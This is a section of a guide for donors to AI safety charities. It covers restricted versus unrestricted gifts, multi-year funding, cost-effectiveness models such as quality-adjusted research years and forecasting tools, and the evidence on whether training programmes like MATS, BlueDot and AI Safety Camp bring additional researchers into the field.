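A charity can spend a general gift as it likes, while a restricted gift is for one project. Donors often restrict gifts to get more of the work they care about, but the restriction may have no effect. Mowshowitz advises donors who care only about AI to make sure that their gifts to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, go to its AI work. Suppose a think tank was going to spend $1 million of its general funds on AI, and Ruth gives it $100,000 for AI alone. It can use her money for AI and move $100,000 of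 its own to something else, so it still spends $1 million on AI. For her whole gift to add to AI spending, she would have to get the think tank to agree to raise its AI budget to $1.1 million.

If Ruth trusts a small charity's leaders and likes everything it does, she should give without restrictions. A restriction makes more sense at a university or a large think tank, where her money could otherwise pay for something unrelated to AI.

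Mowshowitz argues for going further and giving good people money with no conditions at all, because having to keep justifying their work distracts them and pushes them towards low-risk projects. He has an interest in the idea, since his own blog depends on such gifts from anonymous donors. He is also a successful example, and we hear little about people who took such money and did little with it. But he is probably right that many donors ask for too much paperwork. He also warns against insisting on being the donor of last resort. If donors fund only projects that would otherwise close, directors learn to leave their best projects without secure funding and spend the money they can count on elsewhere.

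A charity that needs to hire can benefit more from a promise of several years' support than from the same sum in one payment. A researcher with a secure job may not leave it for a post with one year of funding. Ruth could offer $300,000 as $150,000 now, $100,000 after a year and $50,000 after two, so the charity has time to replace her money as her payments shrink. She should set the whole sum aside in cash at the start, so a fall in AI shares can't force her to break the promise.

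The later payments can depend on a few milestones within the charity's control. A research group might promise to publish an experiment whatever the result. A model tester could agree not to sign any contract that lets a developer block its findings, and a training programme could agree to contact every graduate after a year, including those who left the field. A policy group might have to draft legislation by a certain date, but it shouldn't lose its funding if the legislature rejects it.

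They should also agree at the start on what would end the support. Hiding a conflict of interest or an unwelcome result should end it at once. If the director leaves or the strategy changes, Ruth should be free to reconsider. MIRI, for example, moved from technical research to campaigning for an international halt to AI development, and a donor who had promised three years of funding for mathematics might not have wanted to pay for the campaign. A missed milestone should normally lead to a conversation first, since the charity may have had a good reason to change its plans.

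A report that takes 40 hours of staff time at $75 an hour costs the charity $3,000, which is 15 per cent of a $20,000 gift but only 1 per cent of a $300,000 one. For a small gift, Ruth should make do with whatever the charity already writes for other donors. For a large one, she could ask for a half-hour call every six months and a short letter once a year. Before she sends the first payment, she should write down what she expects to happen at that charity and at the ones she turned down. In two years she can check all of them to see whether she chose well.

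## Estimating what a gift buys

GiveWell can estimate what it costs to save a life because researchers have given bed nets to some villages and not to others, then counted the deaths in both. Nobody can run that trial for AI safety. The catastrophe hasn't happened, there is no second world without the grants to compare with this one, and if the catastrophe never happens, nobody will know which grants helped. People who evaluate AI safety charities therefore count something earlier in the theory of change and hope that it reduces the danger.

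| What they count | Kind of charity | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Additional researchers | Training programme | How good they are and what they work on |
| Quality-adjusted research years | Training programme, research group | The work of officials, campaigners and lobbyists |
| Papers and tools that others use | Research group, model tester | Whether the users made AI any safer |
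| Policies changed | Policy group | Who else pushed for the change, and whether anyone enforces it |
| Minutes of video watched | Media project | What viewers did afterwards |

Arb Research assessed a training programme called AI Safety Camp by counting the additional researchers it produced. Arb tentatively concluded that paying for new researchers in this way does slightly more good than funding a typical AI safety project, but warned that the answer depends heavily on one's views about AI safety.

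### What $1 million of training buys

Whatever the unit, the calculation is the same:

cost per additional result = cost ÷ (result with the programme − result without it).

Suppose a training programme spends $40,000 on each participant, and 80 per cent of participants later work in AI safety. It might tell donors that it produces an entrant for $50,000 ($40,000 divided by 0.8). But if 50 per cent of participants would have entered the field anyway, the programme adds only 30 entrants for every 100 participants, at about $133,000 each. If 70 per cent would have entered anyway, it adds ten, at $400,000 each.

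At $40,000 a place, Ruth's $1 million would train 25 people, and 20 of them would end up in the field. The table shows how many of those 20 would be there because of the programme.

| Would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 12.5 | $80,000 |
| 50 per cent | 7.5 | $133,000 |
| 70 per cent | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| 78 per cent | 0.5 | $2 million |

The programme can check the 80 per cent by looking up its graduates on LinkedIn, but it has no such record of what they would have done otherwise. Ruth may have bought twelve careers or half of one, depending on how many would have entered the field anyway. A high placement rate doesn't settle the matter, because a programme that picks people who are already determined to work in AI safety will place nearly all of them but change few of their careers. If there is also an even chance that another funder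 would have paid for the places, every cost in the table doubles.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) points out that an additional entrant may also take a job that someone equally good would have filled. If this is true of 40 per cent of them, Ruth's 7.5 additional entrants fall to 4.5, at $222,000 each. Finding out means asking employers who else they would have hired, and none of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited had published anything on this.

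Counting people can also make a programme look worse than it is. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that his programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, including many who would have arrived eventually. Suppose each additional entrant works in the field for ten years, and everyone who would have come anyway starts one year sooner. If 50 per cent would have come anyway, Ruth's money buys 87.5 extra years of work (75 from the additional entrants and 12.5 from the others) at $11,400 each. If 70 per cent would have come anyway, it buys 42.5 years at $23,500 each. Raising this unseen share from 50 to 70 per cent therefore roughly doubles the cost per extra year of work, whereas it triples the cost per additional entrant.

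Programmes could estimate that number much better than they do by comparing applicants who just missed a place with those who just got one, since the two groups are probably very similar. If 60 per cent of the near misses enter the field, compared with 80 per cent of those who just got in, the programme adds 20 entrants per 100 places at that level of ability, at a cost of $200,000 per added entrant. The figure might be quite different for the strongest participants.

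### The Center for AI Safety's models

The most detailed public models date from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety wanted to compare programmes for students with programmes for working researchers. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to fool them.

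Other kinds of work count for more or less than this. A professor's year counts as ten, and a year from an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth. The modellers gave research on trojans (hidden flaws that make an AI system misbehave when someone triggers them) ten times the weight of adversarial robustness, and some topics a hundred times. Work done a year from now counts for 20 per cent less than work done today. For each participant, the model calculates

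QARYs = researcher type × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

and subtracts the same sum for a world without the programme.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* works through a simple case. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do will work on adversarial robustness from graduation in two years' time until year 60, whereas without the programme their research would have no relevance to safety. That gives 58 years × 0.02, or 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, at about $17,000 each. Applying the usual time discount of 20 per cent a year, which this calculation leaves out, reduces the 58 years to the equivalent of less than three and raises the cost to about $350,000 per QARY.

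The table gives the full results, with the cost per QARY worked out from the published totals.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a leading AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| Workshop at a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
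| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Comparison: a gifted scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Comparison: a gifted doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

The social event looks 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) explains that each guest cost only about $15, that many were professors, and that in the model every guest's research shifts very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. The guest count was a rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes. The modellers estimated the shift in research by asking practitioners for their impressions, which they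 conceded was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". If the true shift was a hundredth of what they assumed, a QARY from the event cost about $3,500, which is more than one from the undergraduate stipends. Ruth also couldn't spend $1 million this way, since it would pay for about 190 such events.

Readers asked how one year of a scientist's work in the comparison rows could equal 84 years. The model assumes a scientist with ten times the average ability who works on trojans, which count tenfold, and small discounts then reduce 100 to 84. A scientist of average ability would produce about 8.4 QARYs at $60,000 each, and the student group would look cheap by comparison. One reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability multiplier and found only values of 1.

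Most of the other inputs are no more reliable. The modellers describe them as "first-pass guesses", mostly second-hand and made after "a short moment of thought". The Atlas organisers were too busy to discuss theirs, so the modellers chose optimistic values where they were unsure. Atlas still came last. The Center for AI Safety's own summer course came second to last, which suggests nobody adjusted the guesses to favour the Center.

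The modellers tested how much their guesses affect the results. Switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant can change a programme's result a thousandfold. The time discount matters less when comparing programmes within each group, but a good deal when comparing student programmes with professional ones. At a discount of 20 per cent a year, about six years of research done eight years from now are worth one year of research done today. Someone who thinks research will become 20 per cent more valuable each year, because there will be more advanced AI to study, would value one year of research done then at more than four years done today. Among the student programmes, the student group comes first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones, because some of its members are already doing doctorates and will produce research soon.

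Ruth can convert her training programme into the same unit. If an additional entrant does ten years of average research starting immediately, the discount reduces it to about 4.5 QARYs. At $133,000 an entrant, each QARY then costs $30,000. If the entrant needs three years to get started, each QARY costs nearly $60,000. If that entrant then works on trojans and Ruth accepts the Center's weight for that topic, the cost falls to $6,000, but this last reduction depends entirely on an opinion about research.

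### "GiveWell for AI Safety"

A writer for Manifund spent about 20 hours trying to evaluate AI safety charities the way GiveWell evaluates health programmes. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* aimed to estimate what an extra donation would achieve at each of more than 50 organisations, but produced no cost figures.

The writer sorted the organisations by theory of change instead. "Guarding" groups use tests, audits and laws to try to stop companies from building or releasing unsafe AI. "Robustness" groups try to make the systems themselves safer. A third category covers groups that help the others. A donor who thinks AI companies will solve the technical problems once someone forces them to should favour guarding, and one who expects the rules to fail or come too late should favour robustness.

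The writer then looked at robustness groups concerned with AI far more capable than people, partly because outsiders find their work hard to judge. The writer listed 13 groups and noted whether each took donations online, was asking for money and had fewer than ten staff. Six were asking for money, and the writer was "pretty unsure how to rank" them. In 20 hours, the writer could find out what each group does and which ones wanted donations, but not which would use the money best or why larger funders hadn't already funded them. The writer expected to reach quite different conclusions after 100 hours, and suggested that Manifund let experts leave anonymous one-click verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team".

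In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) whether anyone had estimated what AI safety charities achieve per dollar. He wanted at least rough figures, such as how much $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction. A cost-effectiveness study that came out a week later included him, and he didn't like the result.

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) estimates how many minutes of viewing each channel produced per dollar, then multiplies the minutes by three scores: how important the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the donor agrees with the message, which can be negative. A randomly chosen person scores 1 for importance, and an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300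 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy about 10 minutes if spent paying people the average world wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement. Those two figures aren't adjusted for quality, so the channels' advantage is smaller than it looks. Manifund has an interest in the subject, since its edition of the paper lists AI safety videos among its most popular projects.

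The study gave Trazzi's TikTok channel a score of 18. He replied that it had missed about nine-tenths of his viewing time and that his grant-funded work had cost $8,000, not $24,000, which would raise the score to 389. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but not to the cost. He counted unpaid weeks because otherwise a creator could look efficient by skipping salary for a while. He thought the right figure was $26,000. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120.

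Michael Dickens, the private donor who reviews AI safety charities, then ranked the channels by views instead of minutes, and Trazzi's TikTok came first by a wide margin. When he weighted views and minutes equally, using their geometric mean, it came fifth. Neither unit is obviously right. The first minute probably teaches a viewer more than the hundredth, but people seldom change careers because of a 30-second clip. 80,000 Hours, which runs one of the channels in the study, thinks an hour of its video could be worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour spent reading its website.

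### Forecasting what outsiders will do

In August 2026, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool used it on 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors. For each one, the tool estimated the chance that by the end of 2028 a named outsider would take a public action that required substantial commitment, based on the project's new work. A passing citation or a social media post didn't count. The forecast outcome varied by project. For the campaign group ControlAI, it was 250 members of parliament from G7 countries other than the United States signing its statements. For a research group, it was usually two outside organisations building on its results.

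The tool made three forecasts for each project, assuming the donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested or all of it. The forecast for no gift allowed for other donors stepping in. The company took care to ask what the gift would cause, because a careful donor's decision to fund a project is a sign that the project is good. Funded projects would therefore do better than others even if the money made no difference.

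The formula used for the training programme also works with these results. ControlAI's chance of success rises from 39 to 70 per cent if it receives $1 million, so an additional success costs $1 million ÷ 0.31, or $3.2 million. The table gives the same calculation for seven of the projects.

| Project | Sum requested | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
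| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $0.5M |
| A policy memo on "token taxes" | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | $1.8M |
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | $3.2M |
| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | $5.6M |
| Tarbell Center | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $5.7M |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $20M |
| Forethought, a research group | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | $32M |

The company sorted its list by the gain in percentage points, which put ControlAI first, but warned readers not to treat the order as a ranking of merit. Dividing the gain by cost puts AI Safety Camp well ahead. The forecasts for partial gifts may be more useful to Ruth. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points and the other $750,000 adds only 16, so if she believes the forecasts, she should give only the first $250,000.

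But she has several reasons not to rely on them. The successes aren't equally valuable, since 250 legislators signing a statement is a much bigger event than safety groups adopting two pieces of work from a training camp. A yes-or-no outcome also leaves out any work that doesn't change whether a charity passes. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalists, will probably pass its test without her, so the forecast would barely reflect any further journalism she pays for. Small gains may also be noise. If the tool is off by three points in either direction, Timaeus's additional success could cost $10 million or be impossible to buy.

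The tool read an average of 39 web pages per proposal and contacted none of the applicants. The company disclosed its commercial interest. It also acknowledged that red flags get too little attention when they barely affect the chance of success. The company left out proposals that didn't suit its question, including some for shared workspaces and public awareness.

By 2029, donors will be able to see which outcomes happened and whether the tool was overconfident. Nobody will be able to check the predicted gains from funding, because each project will have received only one sum of money and we can't observe what would have happened with a different one. Forecasting still gives a donor an explicit guess about what would happen without the gift, which is more than most charities offer.

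### Pricing a researcher in malaria donations

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates the final outcome by combining guesses about the danger from AI, how much one more researcher reduces it, whether someone else would have done the job, and how many people are at risk. It then converts the answer into the donation to GiveWell's charities that would do as much good. With inputs that the writer considers very conservative, one early-career researcher's work is worth a few million dollars a year in such donations. At $5,000 a life, $3 million would save 600 lives.

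The writer has since added that the post only shows what follows from sceptical assumptions about AI, and that anyone using the calculator should enter their own numbers. In the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a reader doubted that the source cited for one input, a forecast from January 2026, had ever existed, having found several articles online that mentioned it by mistake. The same reader thought that adjusting the inputs mattered less than whether people planning a career in AI safety could first explain why some past safety work did harm and how they would avoid doing the same. This is a strong criticism, because if the work might increase the danger, the researcher's value could be negative, and choosing the other inputs carefully would not reveal this.

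### Do such numbers help?

Dickens thinks people should make more of these estimates, though he also thinks nobody can produce one for AI safety with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He told Trazzi that the modeller has to invent uncertain inputs, that readers will disagree widely about them, and that different inputs will give radically different answers. The video study supports both views. Its scores were unreliable, but they were much easier to argue with than a funder's simple preference for long videos would have been. Because the spreadsheet was public, Trazzi could identify the figures he disputed and Dickens could test another unit within a day.

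Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell and later on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, gave reasons why an estimate may not be worth the effort. Research fashions change within a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication, and an AI safety estimate would be out of date long before then. She also thought fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results, though the Anthropic listing may be changing that.

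Some estimates exist but are kept private. A Longview adviser said that Longview uses them when advising donors. Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that large funders gain little by publishing theirs, since they will get money anyway and would invite criticism. In a small field, it is also hard to publish an unflattering number about people one knows.

The models give good reason to worry that numbers favour whatever is easy to count. The QARY gives no value to the work of a politician or a lobbyist. Abramovitch and Austin began with YouTube because it had the most accessible data, not because they thought videos were the best use of money. If donors followed these models, policy groups would lose funding for reasons unrelated to their work. A charity that knows its donors count placements also has a reason to admit people who hardly need its help.

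Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, offered a sensible compromise in the discussion with Trazzi. He thought a single ranking would fail because people disagree too deeply about AI, but that estimates could be useful if the people making them first stated a set of beliefs and then worked out what another million dollars would do if those beliefs were true. Someone who wants an immediate pause in AI development and someone who trusts companies to act on test results could then each use the estimates that fit their beliefs.

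### When to use a rough ranking

Suppose Ruth is comparing the $40,000 programme with one that costs $25,000 a place and sends 60 per cent of its participants into the field. If half of each group would have entered anyway, the cheaper programme costs $250,000 per additional entrant, compared with $133,000 for the other. Ruth doesn't know the true share who would have entered anyway, but if it is the same for both programmes, the $40,000 one costs less per additional entrant whenever that share is above 27 per cent. She can therefore be fairly confident about which programme is better value, even with little idea of what either costs per additional entrant.

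The ranking is much less certain if the two programmes recruit different people. If 60 per cent of the more expensive programme's participants would have entered the field anyway, but only 40 per cent of the cheaper one's, the costs per additional entrant are $200,000 and $125,000 respectively, and the cheaper programme comes out ahead. Ruth should then stop calculating and find out where each programme gets its applicants.

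She should also rank without a formula when the charities do different kinds of work. To compare a training programme with a policy group, she would have to decide how many researchers are worth one clause in a law, and she would probably choose a number that gave the answer she already favoured. She should do the same when the gift is small. Twenty hours of modelling got the Manifund writer only as far as a shortlist, so it makes little sense for a gift of $20,000.

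Ruth could make a rough ranking by comparing each charity with one she has already examined, such as FAR.AI, and asking which of the two she would rather give the next $100,000. For each answer, she should write down her reason and the fact that would change her mind, then ask two people with different views of AI to do the same without seeing her list. If all three put a charity near the top, she can spend her remaining hours checking it. Where they disagree, she should compare their reasons before attempting any numerical estimates.

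## Evidence on training and career programmes

The cost of bringing one more person into AI safety depends mainly on how many participants would have entered the field anyway, and no training programme seems to have measured this properly. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programmes, examined what 17 of them had published. None had compared its participants with applicants it rejected. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave its full cost per result. By her count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

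Training is the best-measured part of AI safety, because anyone can look up where a graduate works. The published figures are fairly good evidence of where graduates ended up, but much weaker evidence that a programme was the reason.

### Where MATS alumni work

Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, repeats the programme's claim that 80 per cent of its former participants went into AI safety or security work, some of them at AI companies or in the US government. The most detailed evidence for such a figure is a 2024 MATS survey of people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The total is 78 per cent, but only about half of the respondents had a job or internship in the field.

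The 72 who replied were 46 per cent of the alumni, and about 85 didn't. The true share working in AI safety could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those 85 did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. People with good news are more likely to answer, so 78 per cent is probably somewhat too high. But Chris Clay found that a similar share had stayed in the field when he looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, a method that didn't depend on replies. He worked quickly and had no formal definition of AI safety work, so his result is only a rough check.

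MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Most respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but the detailed figures are hard to use. The analysis gives the share as 50 to 80 per cent or more in one place, while its table gives 83 to 100 per cent for every cohort. The table also puts all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at leading AI companies. The analysis treats the results as an upper limit, as Ruth should, because engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer.

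### How many would have come anyway

Selective programmes choose people who were likely to succeed without them, so it is hard to tell how much the programmes helped. Economists have the same problem with elite colleges, whose graduates earn more than other people. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) adapted an earlier method that compares students who applied to similar colleges. For men, the earnings advantage of a more selective college disappeared once the analysis accounted for selection.

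In MATS's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the survey's most important finding, since people willing to do unpaid research are the most likely to have found another way into AI safety. She may be right, but someone with savings might also have accepted an unpaid place because they couldn't find a mentor anywhere else.

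MATS also asked what the programme had changed. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. Ten per cent said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. One participant said Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. If so, that one organisation may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, but the participant was grateful to the programme and may have overstated its role.

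BlueDot has a better estimate for an older course. In 2022 its alignment course offered places to 342 people, at a cost of £440 each. The organisers judged from the applications that 18 of the 342 already worked in AI safety. Two years later, after searching online and surveying alumni, they counted 123 who did, or 36 per cent. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The organisers believe most of the other 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course.

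If all 20 came because of the course, it changed the careers of 6 per cent of the people it accepted, at about £7,500 each. If it deserves credit for all 105, the cost was about £1,400 each. The organisers were judging their own work, but the applications recorded people's plans before the course could influence them, so the estimate is more reliable than one based on what alumni remember.

BlueDot has raised $35 million and now teaches far more people, but the figures it publishes about them are less useful. It says that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no count of graduates and no explanation of the method.

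AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into small research teams, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research surveyed the camp's participants and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Arb also looked up 101 people from three camps, whether or not they had replied. This produced several estimates of how many became AI safety researchers because of the camp:

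| Method | Share | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First AI or AI safety publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 (21%) | None would have published otherwise |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (8%) | The camp changed the careers of the other eight |
| Survey replies calling the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (17%) | Everyone else is like those who replied |
| The same four people as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | The camp changed nobody who didn't reply |

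Arb preferred the 8 per cent figure and settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent. It estimated that each new researcher costs roughly $12,000 to $30,000, based on 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. At 1.6 per cent, the cost would be $37,500 to $187,500 with the same budgets.

The camp paid for the assessment, and Arb's directors had taken part in the camp themselves. The main investigator had no connection with the camp. He expected to find almost nobody whose career it had changed, and the result surprised him. Even his preferred figure of 8 per cent depends on a judgement about eight people, some of whom might have moved into AI safety without the camp.

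The estimates for BlueDot and the camp are similar, at 6 and 8 per cent. Both programmes were cheap and took many beginners, so neither figure is much of a guide to MATS. But they do show that a programme can change few careers and still be good value. The hypothetical programme costing $40,000 per participant had an 80 per cent placement rate, but it cost $133,000 per additional entrant if half of its participants would have entered the field anyway. However, beginners who take a short course often need a place on a longer programme afterwards, which also costs money.

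### Other fellowships and career grants

Most other programmes publish even less. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in its recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, gives the numbers behind its 70 per cent figure (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations. Kairos, which runs several programmes, raised $50 million after what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

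GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people for it, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025. These are impressive places to work, but a donor also needs to know how many people the programme trained and what the rest went on to do.

Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks the richest programmes publish so little because they have less reason to commission assessments. He believes AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly. He also said Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never shared the results. Ruth should ask Coefficient for them. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, published its own assessment after reading the audit. It says the assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per result, and it plans to follow rejected applicants from its next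 cohort.

Career-transition grants pay people's living costs while they study or start doing research. Coefficient Giving says recipients of its grants and scholarships have started research organisations and done foundational technical work, but it gives no success rate. Arb Research calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for learning new skills cost $53,000 for a year of support. Even if every such grant created a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the cost per researcher would be higher than Arb's main estimate for AI Safety Camp. The comparison is rough because the grants may support people at a later stage than the camp does.

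### Do jobs at AI companies count?

In its 2024 survey, MATS generally counted people on AI companies' safety teams as working on alignment. Only one of the 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful), though two more alumni later said they did. In Clay's larger sample, 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The definition of AI safety work therefore matters most for whether people on the safety teams are counted.

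People who count these jobs point out that the companies control the most powerful models, and that a safety method does little good unless those companies use it. The companies also pay the salaries, so once a donor has paid for someone's training, that person's research costs charities nothing.

Some defenders of these programmes would accept one that sent half its graduates into capabilities work, because it would still raise the proportion of people working on safety. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 100 to each group reduces the ratio from 10 to 1 to about 9 to 1. This argument is weak if the danger comes from AI advancing too quickly, because the extra 100 people on capabilities would speed up AI progress whatever the ratio.

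Critics think even the safety teams do some harm, because their work can make products easier to sell and a researcher hired for safety can move to another team. The companies are also rich enough to train their own staff, so a charity that trains people for them may just be saving them money on recruitment.

Jobs on AI companies' safety teams should count in a programme's favour, since a good researcher there can prevent harm that nobody outside the company can. But they should count for less than jobs at independent testers or in government, which have much less money to train and attract people. Ruth should ask for separate figures for each group and count capabilities jobs against the programme.

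### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Nearly every programme already has the application records it needs to test itself by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. It could look up where both groups were working 18 months later. The programme should publish its definition of success before looking at any results. Otherwise it could run the test privately and release the results only if they were flattering. Whoever looks up the careers shouldn't know which applicants were accepted.

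A more elaborate version, regression discontinuity, uses the scores of many applicants to look for a sudden jump in success at the cut-off. Other fields already use these methods. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a 2018 study of early-career research grants that compared applicants close to the funding threshold.

The test works only if luck plays a large part in who gets in near the cut-off, and the evidence suggests it does. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The two who eventually did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". In an analysis by MATS (2026), application materials explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. That analysis covers only people who got in, who differ from one another less than applicants as a whole do.

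The sample size needed depends on how big a difference the programme makes. The table shows how many people each group needs for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming that 80 per cent of accepted applicants end up in AI safety.

| Share of near misses who enter anyway | Programme's effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | about 36 |
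| 60% | 20 points | about 80 |
| 70% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 75% | 5 points | about 1,100 |

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, 126 offers and a waiting list of 63 for the summer 2026 programme. If MATS compared those 63 people with the 63 lowest-ranked people it accepted, it could reliably detect an effect of about 22 points, or about 16 with two such cohorts. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so it would have to pool its data with other programmes. Regression discontinuity usually needs several times as many people as a simple comparison.

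MATS's mentors each rank their own applicants, so the comparison would have to match people who applied to the same mentor. About 26 per cent of the 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent of newcomers. If some near misses get into MATS later, the test will understate the programme's effect. Other near misses will join a different fellowship. For them, the test measures how much better MATS is than the alternatives, which matters more to a donor paying for one more place.

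Programmes would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their old scores this way. For future applicants, they could add a consent box to the application form.

An organiser who has worked with ML4Good raised a more serious objection. In a group of 15, he expects that the best three will often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the test doesn't compare those three with anyone. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither has data, but a donor could still use the test to decide whether to pay for a bigger cohort, because the extra places would go to applicants near the cut-off.

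Another reader suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that MATS mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, and that the field may have only a few years before AI becomes extremely capable. Both are reasonable objections to a lottery, but looking up past applicants wouldn't change who gets in or take up mentors' time.

### Whether graduates find posts

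Another place on a course isn't worth much if graduates can't find work, or if they only take jobs that equally good people would have filled. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated in October 2026 that 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide were working full time on making AI go well. If every graduate needed a new post, the field would have to roughly double in a year.

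The real shortage of posts is smaller than that, because some graduates return to a doctorate or already have a job, and Clay found that 11 per cent of alumni did another fellowship afterwards. Funding has also grown very quickly this year, which should create more jobs. But more people want to enter the field too. Applications to MATS rose from 878 for its seventh cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*.

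The 2024 MATS survey gives some idea of how graduates did in an easier job market. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and 64 per cent of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Yet 39 per cent of alumni wanted help finding jobs. One had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had started to doubt that they would make any difference.

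Erwan thinks a shortage of talent is holding the field back, and many employers would agree, but they mostly mean senior people. In late 2025 MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire very selectively and turn away promising candidates. Kidd finds strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. MATS has a stake in the question, but this conclusion does little to help it raise money for more places.

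Training programmes can still help employers who have plenty of applicants, because a place on a competitive fellowship is a quick sign that someone is good. It is harder to tell whether they also add new candidates. The closest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, whose headhunting led to 15 hires of people the employer wasn't otherwise considering. Nobody seems to have published data on how long AI safety jobs stay vacant, which would help show how scarce good applicants are.

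### What to ask a training programme

Ruth can reasonably believe that most graduates of a selective programme like MATS work in AI safety. But nobody has tested whether the programme put most of them there, so she shouldn't assume either way. A cheap introductory course may be better value even though most of its students never enter the field. On present evidence, funding another place for a junior researcher is probably worth less than helping an experienced person to supervise several, or training people for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

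Before giving, she should ask for three figures:

1. How many of the people who started the programme two years ago work in AI safety today, out of everyone who started? The answer should separate independent organisations and government, AI companies' safety teams, other jobs at AI companies, and people working alone, and count those the programme couldn't trace.
2. How many of the applicants who narrowly missed a place that year work in AI safety today?
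3. Of the graduates who looked for a post, how many found a paid one within a year?

A programme should be able to produce the first figure from public profiles in a few days. If it has never worked out the second, Ruth could offer $10,000 towards the study, on condition that the programme publishes the plan in advance and the result whatever it is.

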